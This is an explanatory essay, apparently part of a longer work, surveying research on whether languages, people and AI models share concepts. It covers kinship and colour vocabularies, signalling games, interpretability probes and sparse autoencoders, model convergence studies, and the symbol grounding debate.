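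Kemp and Regier compared 487 real systems of kinship terms with a sample of the roughly $10^{55}$ possible ones. Most of the real systems were close to the best available trade-off between simplicity and precision. They counted words in English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative. Those counts may be a poor guide to societies where people live with different relatives. Kemp and Regier also accepted that local customs of marriage and residence shape kinship terms.

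*On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* replaces description length with a version of the information bottleneck. It also shows that artificial agents can arrive at near-optimal systems by learning to communicate.

Natural latents explain little about why languages differ in which concepts get a short word. An English speaker can easily think about her mother's mother, but she needs a longer phrase to refer to her specifically. Usefulness seems to be a large part of the reason for these differences.

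### No word for "an even number of"

Quantifying words such as "many" and "few", which latent variables could not explain, also vary less across languages than they could. "Many people ride a heavy bike to work" implies "Many people ride a bike to work", whereas "Few people ride a bike to work" implies "Few people ride a heavy bike to work". A quantifying word is monotone if the implication always holds in one of these directions, either from the specific to the general or from the general to the specific.

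In 1981, Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that every simple quantifying word in every language is either monotone or equivalent to monotone ones joined by "and". For example, "exactly three" means "at least three and at most three". "An even number of" is neither, since adding one cyclist can make a true sentence false and adding another can make it true again. If Barwise and Cooper are right, no language has a simple word for it.

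Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik think that ease of learning may explain why languages agree on monotone meanings. Neural networks and human adults both learn these meanings more easily. Being even in number is as real a property as being more than half, and objects do not cluster in a way that favours either. So languages can agree for reasons unrelated to natural latents, and their agreement about nouns could also have several causes.

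### Whole vocabularies

Molly Lewis, who repeated the experiments on words like "fep", has also compared whole vocabularies. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program gives each word based on the words that appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so the distance between two words' embeddings roughly measures how different their meanings are.

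Lewis and colleagues did this for Wikipedia in 35 languages and for 38,500 essays written in English by native speakers of those languages. Because the essays are all in English, their words can be compared without translation. For each of the 595 pairs of languages, they tested whether words that were close together in one were also close together in the other.

The languages agreed better within clusters of related words than between clusters. For example, most languages put "earth" near "sun", but they differ in how close words about astronomy are to words about religion. With ten clusters, the correlation between languages was 0.058 higher within clusters in the essays and 0.038 higher in Wikipedia. The differences were small, but they were very consistent in the essays and grew with the number of clusters. Languages also agreed better about concrete words than abstract ones. An earlier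 study of 21 areas of vocabulary had found no such effect, perhaps because it compared each word only with its nearest neighbours.

This is roughly what we would expect from natural latents. The theorems give reasons for Alice's and Bob's clusters to match, but no reason for both of them to associate food with family. But the support is fairly weak, because embeddings record which words people use together, not what the words refer to. Greek and Japanese speakers could write very different things about the sun while agreeing about what it is.

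Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, described each concept by its links to 13 dimensions taken from brain research, such as colour, taste, touch, number and emotion. In embeddings from 53 languages, these descriptions matched better across languages than descriptions based on distances to all the other words. The average correlations, on a transformed scale, were 0.63 for the 13 dimensions and 0.42 for the distances.

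Fu and colleagues then asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic concepts on the same dimensions. About 66% of the variation in the ratings was common to all participants, and only 4% was specific to a language. Most of the remaining 30% presumably comes from individual differences and noise.

Languages look similar when researchers compare broad sensory and emotional qualities, and less similar when they compare every association. Fu and colleagues note that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions partly because they compared words with different sets of other words.

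Languages spoken in similar climates also had more similar meanings, even after Fu and colleagues accounted for geographical distance, culture and shared ancestry. In the ratings, this result rests on eight languages, which is very few for separating the effect of climate from that of other factors that vary with it. If the result is right, it fits a theory in which people's concepts depend on what they observe.

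### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

Speakers of one language can also differ from each other. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked each of them about one animal or politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered each question twice, and 88% of the second answers matched the first.

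The researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only if the data justify it. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

People were poor at judging how many others agreed with them. On most questions they expected about two thirds to agree, however many really did. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people rated features, found a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

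English speakers who use the name "Joe Biden" are talking about the same man even if their beliefs about him differ, just as people with false beliefs about Gödel are still talking about Gödel. If a word's meaning were its conceptual role (the whole pattern of inferences and associations that links its concept to others), most pairs of speakers would mean different things by "Joe Biden", which is hard to believe. *Avoiding Conflict* likewise argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts.

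The results are therefore less of a problem for natural latents than they first seem. Two people can agree about which birds are penguins and still disagree about whether penguins are more like chickens or whales, because they care about different features. People in different groups may also give the same answers to most of the questions. But the results show that a shared word is poor evidence that people share a concept in detail.

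In small communities, even colour words can vary widely from person to person. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania named on average only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and that each tile received about eight different names. Yet 74% of the groups of tiles that one person called by the same name fell within a single colour category common to the world's languages. The community as a whole had words for all of these categories, though no individual did.

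### One whistle or two

A vocabulary works only if speakers and listeners use it in the same way. Quine doubted that conventions could explain how they do this, because people could hardly have agreed on their first words without already having words to agree in. David Lewis replied in his 1969 book *Convention* that a convention doesn't need an agreement.

For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how people deal with a recurring problem. Nearly everyone conforms to it and expects others to, and each person prefers to conform as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that each person would have followed if the others had. Driving on the left, for example, is a convention because driving on the right would work just as well. All this must also be common knowledge.

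Lewis used signalling games to explain how a signal could get its meaning. Suppose Alice can see whether a flock of sheep is heading for the north gate or the south gate, and each is equally likely. Bob can't see the sheep but has to open one gate. Alice can whistle once or twice, and both of them want Bob to open the gate the sheep are heading for. The table shows how often he does so for each combination of Alice's rule for whistling and Bob's rule for choosing a gate.

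| Alice's rule | Bob: once north, twice south | Bob: once south, twice north | Bob: always north | Bob: always south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once for north, twice for south | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice for north, once for south | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always once | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always twice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. A single whistle means that the sheep are at the north gate in one system and at the south gate in the other. The two systems work equally well, but once Alice and Bob are using one, neither has any reason to change alone. They could also get stuck without a signalling system. If Alice always whistles once and Bob always opens the north gate, neither can improve the result alone.

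The translation theorem might guarantee that Alice and Bob both have a variable for where the sheep are. It doesn't determine which value one whistle stands for, because that depends on what Alice and Bob do. Their convention also determines whether a signal is correct. If Alice misjudges where the sheep are and gives the whistle for the wrong gate, her signal is false even though she used the rule sincerely.

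The game doesn't determine whether the whistle means "The sheep are at the north gate" or "Open the north gate," so it doesn't answer Demski's question about what somebody asserts by shouting "Ball!"

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use a general version of Lewis's game to measure how useful a language $L$ is:

$$I(L) = \sum_{p} P(p) \sum_{e \in L} P_S(e \mid p) \sum_{p'} P_R(p' \mid e)\, u(p,p').$$

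Here $p$ is what the speaker wants to convey, $e$ is the expression the speaker chooses, and $p'$ is what the listener takes it to mean. $P(p)$ is how often speakers need to convey $p$, and $u(p,p')$ is how good the result is, with partial credit possible when $p'$ is close to $p$. $P_S$ and $P_R$ describe how the speaker and the listener behave. For the sheep, the formula gives the percentages in the table.

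### Dark pebbles and large pebbles

The sheep are always at one gate or the other, so there is only one sensible way to divide the possibilities. Suppose instead that a village collects pebbles that are dark or pale and large or small, with all four combinations equally common. With colour and size as the observables, the only natural latent is a constant, because knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. The village has only two words for pebbles, although everyone can see both differences.

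Some jobs, such as making mosaics, depend on a pebble's colour, and others, such as filling a wall, depend on its size. The listener knows the job, hears one word and guesses the feature that matters. The table shows how often the guess is right.

| What the two words distinguish | Colour jobs | Size jobs | Equal numbers of both | 60% colour jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark from pale | 100% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
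| Large from small | 50% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| One of the four kinds from the other three | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Large dark and small pale from the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

There are seven ways to divide four kinds of pebble between two words. If the jobs are equally common, six of these are equally useful, and which one the village uses can depend only on its history. If 60% of the jobs depend on colour, the most useful words are ones for dark and pale.

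Even then, the village may not adopt them. Suppose everyone already has words for large and small. If one villager starts using those two words for dark and pale, he will be understood only half the time, assuming that listeners guess the colour at random. If he keeps using them for size, he will be understood 70% of the time. The worse vocabulary can therefore survive because everybody knows it.

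What people need to talk about influences their vocabulary. A study of words for snow and ice, summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, traced some of the differences between languages to how much their speakers need to talk about these things. The differences probably don't come from perception, since people in warm countries can presumably tell snow from ice.

### Natural latents or communicative need?

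The best evidence for natural latents is that languages agree more within clusters of related words, and more about concrete things than abstract ones. Natural latents and communicative need can both explain why so much of the variation in Fu and colleagues' ratings was common to all speakers, since people everywhere have similar senses and needs. Kinship words and words for snow favour communicative need, because speakers of different languages can draw the same distinctions but have short words for different ones.

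Colour partly fits both theories. The convex categories reflect the structure of human colour vision, and the information bottleneck adds a reason for a language to have a certain number of them. The conclusion in the title of *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) is probably right.

Experiments with artificial speakers support a role for communication in shaping colour vocabularies. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a communication game in which they had to tell colours apart. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human ones do, but only when they had to use discrete signals. The researchers concluded that efficient colour naming doesn't require specifically human biology.

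That conclusion may not extend to the categories themselves. In a similar experiment, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* gave its artificial speakers colours in coordinates based on human vision, so the experiment doesn't show whether speakers with very different eyes would develop the same words.

Communication alone may not be enough either. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, compared several ways a vocabulary could develop. The most human-like results came from networks that both communicated and learned the vocabulary from earlier learners. Communication alone, learning alone, and the greater ease of learning convex categories each explained human color naming less well.

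None of these studies measured natural latents. A direct test would calculate the mediation and redundancy errors for many kinds of things, as Lorell did for irises, and check whether languages agree most about the kinds with the smallest errors. It would also have to compare kinds that people have equal need to talk about, since otherwise a positive result could support either theory.

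## Do AI models contain the concepts that our words express?

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, which they cannot do with the variables in a speaker's head. But it is hard to decide which numbers, or combinations of them, amount to concepts.

### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector to take account of the tokens before it. The numbers that the layers produce are the model's activations. The model predicts the next token from the vector that the last layer produces for the text so far.

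Call that vector $f(x)$, where $x$ is the text so far. The model also stores a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$ that could come next. It scores each token by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$. The probability of a token is then

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

If one token scores 1 more than another, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability.

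Each vector is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A concept is a direction in that space if changing only that concept always moves the point in the same direction. In many models the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man", so that direction seems to express gender.

### Why gender might be a direction

Nobody programs such directions into a model. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives them from a theory in which text is generated from hidden yes-or-no variables. One variable might be whether the next word refers to someone royal, and another whether it refers to a man. The text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles the first but leaves the second open. Open variables take values at random, with probabilities that depend only on the settled ones.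 All the values together determine the next word, and each word corresponds to one set of values.

According to the formula for the probabilities,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{king}\mid x)}{P(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big[g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big].$$

If the model gives the same odds for "king" against "queen" as for "man" against "woman" whenever the text leaves gender open, then the step from "queen" to "king" and the step from "woman" to "man" have the same dot product with the vector of every such text. The two steps are therefore parallel, except for differences that don't affect the odds for any of these texts.

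Real text rarely meets this condition exactly, so Jiang and colleagues also argue from texts that settle gender. After "Her Majesty the", the word "king" is almost impossible, so a model must give "queen" a far higher score. After any text that settles gender, it must likewise score one word in every such pair far above the other. Models learn by gradient descent, which gradually changes their numbers to reduce their errors. In a simplified version of the task, gradient descent provably turns all the steps for gender towards a single direction. In simulations, directions appeared even when the relations between the hidden variables were random, and some of the theory's predictions also held in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta.

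These hidden variables need not be natural latents. Suppose every text determines whether the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. Royalty is then an exact natural latent over the text and the next word, because it can be determined from either one and, once it is known, the text gives no further information about the word. Gender isn't a natural latent, because it can't be determined from the text. The argument from equal odds still implies that gender has a direction, so finding a direction for a concept doesn't show that the concept is a natural latent.

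### What a probe can find

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. They might collect the activations for 1,000 French sentences and 1,000 English ones, train the probe on half of them and test it on the rest. If it does well, the activations contain information about the language of the sentence.

A probe can find information in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Similarly, if a library catalogue lists the length of each book, someone can use it to find the books with more than 300 pages, even if the librarians pay no attention to length. The model computes every activation from the text, so the text contains all the information that a probe could find. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) therefore measures how accurately a probe classifies inputs from a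 hidden layer separately from how accurately the network itself classifies them.

An internal representation of something has to carry information about it and be useful to the system as information about it. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes the usual method, with truthfulness as an example. Researchers average the activations for several true statements and subtract the average for similar false ones. They can then add the result, called a "steering vector", to the activations while the model runs. Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, which doesn't suit every concept. In one of Goodfire's experiments, the activations lay along a curved surface, and following the curve made a car move smoothly up and down a hill.

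Sometimes an intervention shows that a model hardly uses some of the vectors it computes. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) tested five versions of a model that computes a series of extra vectors while answering questions about pictures. The experimenters cut the series short, swapped in vectors from other examples, or added noise. None of this changed the score by more than about 4 points, and the largest change was an improvement.

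Even if pushing a model's activations far along a direction changes the output, that direction may not usually affect it, because a large push can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder can find things that researchers did not think to look for, which probes cannot. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector by adding together just a few of those directions. Researchers then look at the texts in which each direction, or feature, is active and try to work out what it stands for.

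Researchers use a large dictionary because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) describe a possible explanation called the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network has more features to store than neurons, so the features have to lie along overlapping directions that involve many neurons.

But the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary affects which features appear. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for scientists, which splits in a larger dictionary into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A condensation could contain both the general concept and the specific ones, with the general one above. A sparse autoencoder has no rule for arranging them this way, so it is hard to say which level of detail comes from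 the model and which from the autoencoder.

Training the dictionary again from a different random start is a useful check. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) did this for a physics model. A feature that is more active for cleaner events appeared in every run and passed the validation tests in three of the four. Another feature passed only in the original run, though similar ones appeared in other runs. In one run, two features together did what a single feature did in the others. Eisenstat's theorem about condensation allows for this kind of mismatch, since a small group of Bob's variables can correspond to one of Alice's. But the runs compare several descriptions of one network, so they test the dictionary method more than they test whether different networks share concepts.

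### Do models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) conjectures that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors were closest in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more matches it had with the vision models.

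Part of their explanation was that fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models can differ in fewer ways. They also thought that models that receive different kinds of sensory input may never match completely, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of latent variables. A point in a hidden space generates both the picture and the caption, and learning recovers that point from either. If this were exactly true, the hidden point would be redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. But "a red car" fits millions of pictures, so nobody can recover the whole scene from the caption. A natural latent over pictures and captions could contain only what both reveal. So the theory gives us reason to expect vision and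 language models to agree about broad kinds of thing and differ about details.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that a vision model and a language model agreed less on an item's ten nearest neighbours when the collection was larger. With 1,024 pictures, an average of 1.35 of the ten were the same in both models. With 15 million, the average was 0.08. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same neighbour in both models because there is hardly any other car. In a large one, its neighbours in the vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size.

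Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement between vision and language models. Longer captions improved agreement, but the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 words. In the large collections, two vision models or two language models still shared 35% to 62% of their nearest neighbours. So models of the same kind organise details consistently, but vision models organise them differently from language models. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when their ability is measured with reasoning tests.

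### Chance, distance and neighbours

Larger models can also look more alike by chance, because their vectors are longer and there are more layers to search for a match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions to measure how high the scores could get by chance. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between a measure of overall similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are near which, but not on the distances between them.

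You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while the overall measure is global and depends on them. So they compared models on the shortest set of links that connects all the items, which is global but ignores exact distances. Better models agreed more on these links too, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

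However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links that models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure adds little to the old one. They also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend by itself, because it uses the best match over all pairs of layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore an open question whether models are converging on the same overall geometry, but their agreement about broad neighbourhoods seems secure.

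*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of such agreement cannot solve the disjunction problem. Two models could have perfectly matching variables, and comparing the models would still not reveal whether those variables stand for cows or for horses in the dark. The paper recommends examining how the models use their variables in tasks, which is close to Millikan's view that content depends on use.

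*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly on the grounds that representations can't converge to reality, which isn't itself a representation. This seems too quick, since Huh and colleagues say that models are converging on a representation of reality. *An ontology of representations* makes the stronger objection that models may be converging on the world as it appears to us, because people produce the training data using human instruments and theories. That would be a problem for the claim that every sufficiently capable mind will find the same concepts, but a reason for optimism about the narrower claim that models share the concepts behind our words.

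### Translation without a dictionary

Comparing neighbours can show that two models are similar, but not that anyone could translate between them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator for models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. They trained it on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages, so it had no matching pairs to learn from.

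The translator converts vectors from either model into a shared space and back out. It is trained to produce translations that statistically resemble the other model's real vectors, give the original vector when translated back, and keep similar passages close together. For each passage, Jha and colleagues checked which of 8,192 vectors in the other model was closest to the translation. It was the vector for the same passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

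The translation theorem guarantees only that a conversion rule exists, but here a program found a usable one from the statistics alone. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), does the same with linear maps, which send parallel directions to parallel directions.

But all these models represent text, mostly from similar sources. The translator learned from search queries and Wikipedia, and its accuracy fell sharply on hospital records, in one case to 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts. And the translator converts whole vectors, so its success doesn't show that both models divide the information into the same concepts.

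### Robins, penguins and compression

A model could agree with other models and still sort things differently from people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The researchers clustered each model's vectors for the items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

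Every model did better than chance, and a typical best score was about 0.55. Size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

The models did worse on typicality. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, so one might expect the vector for "robin" to be closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, and for BERT it was 0.38. This is a fairly narrow test, because a model could store typicality without placing typical members near the name of the category.

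Shani and colleagues also asked whether models and people strike the same balance between compression and detail. They scored a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for an item and $\bar e_c$ is the centre of its category. The first term is the number of bits that the category gives about which item it is, and the rest measures how spread out the categories are. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters beat the human categories however many clusters there were, and Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively while people keep richer distinctions.

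The measurements don't fully support this. The score measures spread among vectors, which the clustering method is designed to reduce, so the models' clusters had an advantage from the start. The scores also had no clear relation to how well models did on a general knowledge test.

Shani and colleagues' score leaves out what people use categories for, which may be the only reason human categories look inefficient. Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found near-optimal colour vocabularies, measured accuracy by what a listener learns from a word, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The result about category boundaries is more solid. Models and people largely agree about what counts as a bird, but disagree more about which birds are the best examples.

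### When can a learner recover hidden concepts?

Researchers in a separate branch of mathematics study when data determine the hidden variables behind them. A variable is identifiable if every model that fits the data contains it, possibly with harmless changes such as a different unit of measurement.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, prove a result of this kind for concepts that are directions. They assume that each observation $X$, such as a picture, is produced from a hidden vector $Z$ by a function $f$. This function may be very complicated, but it never maps two different hidden vectors to the same observation. A concept such as redness is a direction $a$, and the dot product $a\cdot Z$ is how red the object is.

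The learner gets one general collection of pictures and several others, each filtered imperfectly by concept. One collection might favour dark red objects and another small ones. If the collections are varied enough, the learner can recover $n$ concepts from $n+2$ of them, so ten concepts take twelve collections. Earlier results typically needed as many collections as the hidden vector has dimensions, which could be thousands.

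Any two learners who fit the data will then have values for redness that differ only in unit and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They may list their concepts in different orders, and the theorem doesn't cover parts of $Z$ that the filtering didn't involve.

| | Natural latents | Rajendran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the learners share | The same predictions about the observables | The same filtered collections |
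| What reveals the concept | Each observable by itself | The whole observation |
| What the other learner's model must be like | Its latent variable mediates between the observables | Its concepts are also directions |
| What follows | Some rule, possibly very complicated, converts its variable into the concept | Its values differ only in unit and zero point |

Rajendran and colleagues assume more about the other learner than Wentworth and Lorell do, so they can reach a stronger conclusion without requiring redundancy. Under their assumptions, a learner could recover redness even if the colour were visible only in one corner of each picture.

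However, somebody must already have the concept to filter the pictures. So the theorem is a poor account of where concepts first come from, but a promising account of how people pass them on through language. When adults call some things "red" and not others, they are filtering a child's examples. Text does something similar for a language model, because people have already sorted the situations it describes by choosing words for them. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that large models learn concepts in roughly this way, but they haven't proved that real models or real text meet the theorem's conditions.

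### New words for machine concepts

If training can give a model our concepts, it might also give it concepts that we lack. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that models build extremely complex concepts from trillions of tokens, and that existing human languages are inadequate for describing them. He proposes inventing new words, as people do when they need to discuss something new.

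In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. They adjusted only that word's vector, using 2,100 examples that paired a request for a certain kind of answer, such as a single sentence or flattery, with a reply of that kind.

They also gave Gemma a questionnaire about what the new word meant, and another model combined Gemma's replies into a description. They then replaced the new word in requests with this description, or with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. The table shows how far each method moved the answers from Gemma's normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

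| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven kinds tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

So the model could often describe a word that it had learned only from examples. Some of its synonyms were odd. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". When the experimenters asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request also worked on another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. But a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it, and nobody seems to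 have tested this.

Most of these experiments began with concepts people already have, but one used a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The experimenters trained this word together with words for "short" and "numerical". The three could be combined in one request, with mixed success. For "short" alone, examples worked better than the new word.

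English has no single word for "more probable according to Gemini", but that phrase expresses the concept. Other machine concepts may also need only a longer expression, just as English speakers say "my mother's mother" to specify a maternal grandmother. The experiments don't show that any machine concept is impossible to describe.

Anthropic (2026) takes the opposite approach and describes activations in ordinary English. It trains two language models together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. If English can express most of what is in an activation, new words are convenient but not necessary. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding, whether or not the models use words in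 their ordinary senses. For example, the two models could come to use "lack" for brevity and still rebuild the activation perfectly.

### What would a natural latent in a network look like?

Suppose each document in a collection is in English or French and is about football or cooking, with all four combinations equally common. The two halves of each document share a language and a topic but are otherwise independent, so they have 2 bits of mutual information. Researchers find a direction for French in a model's activations. It satisfies redundancy, because the language can be identified from either half of a document. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because someone who already knows the language can still learn the topic of one half from the other, which is 1 bit of information. The natural latent is the language and the topic together.

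Even so, when one model has a direction for French, any other model with the same predictions must also contain the document's language somewhere in its activations. When a model continues a document, the first half can affect the second only through the model's activations, so the activations as a whole mediate between the halves. A mediator determines every redundant variable, meaning every variable that can be worked out from either half alone, and the document's language is one of these.

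That guarantee means little, because the activations as a whole may amount to a copy of the first half, like the newspaper that Bob memorised. To find a natural latent inside the network, researchers would need a small part of the activations, perhaps two directions, that satisfies both conditions by itself, with errors much smaller than those of a constant. They could test mediation by keeping the two directions as they are and replacing the rest of the activations with those from another document in the same language and on the same topic. If the two directions mediate, the model's predictions for the second half should hardly change.

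To find a condensation, researchers would need a whole system of variables, with a list of the passages or questions to which each one contributes. They would then have to show that the system's score is close to the lowest possible for every set of questions, or at least for a large sample of sets. Sparse autoencoders are instead trained to find features that are rarely active and that rebuild the activations well. Their training doesn't include a check of whether the features are independent once the more general ones are known.

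Nobody seems to have published either test. The closest attempts are informal experiments with small image-generating networks, which revealed little about how the networks work internally. One practical obstacle is that the mediation error depends on how probable one half of a document is given only the candidate variable, and this probability is hard to estimate for texts of any length.

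## Do the words a language model produces refer to anything?

Suppose researchers found a small part of a model's activations that worked as a natural latent for coconuts and matched the variable in people's heads. This would not settle whether the word "coconut" in the model's output refers to coconuts.

Whether a model's words refer to anything is easily confused with two other questions: whether the model itself refers to anything by using them, and whether its internal states refer to anything. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green describes a neighbour who sees a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful." The word "deerhound" refers to deerhounds, but the neighbour is referring to the wolfhound. So a model's words might refer to things even if the model itself never does. The question about internal states is also separate from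 the one about words, since some neurons in the visual cortex plausibly represent edges though they produce no words.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would only lead to more symbols. Harnad thought the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by rules, were in the same position. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the symbol grounding problem as the question of how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, instead of borrowing it from the people who interpret them. Harnad proposed connecting the symbols to representations that come from the senses.

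The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller revived the problem for language models in 2020. They imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Later it cuts the cable and sends its own replies. It has never seen a coconut, and it may not realise that the signals mean anything.

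Their argument assumes that meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus receives only form, and so does a model that learns only from text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) quotes their conclusion that such a system "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer questions like that well, so the prediction looks wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the castaways may never notice the octopus.

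A better reply is that the argument concerns what the octopus can learn. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, so a word can refer to something its user can't identify. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) point out that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether a system like the octopus could produce meaningful language.

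Sharing latent variables with the castaways wouldn't connect the octopus with coconuts rather than with a different fruit that looked and tasted the same. The octopus may well have some of these variables if it predicts the messages as well as the castaways do. But as with water on Twin Earth, the messages would have been the same if the islands had grown the other fruit.

### Can relations between words be enough?

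Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered Bender and Koller in 2022 by arguing that a word's meaning is its conceptual role. Models record the relations between words in great detail. If those relations give words their meanings, a model can have at least some meanings without any contact with the things the words describe.

The theory works most naturally for logical words. You can infer "it is raining and it is cold" from the separate sentences "it is raining" and "it is cold", and you can infer either of them from the combined sentence. On this view, a system that consistently follows these rules means the same thing by "and" as we do.

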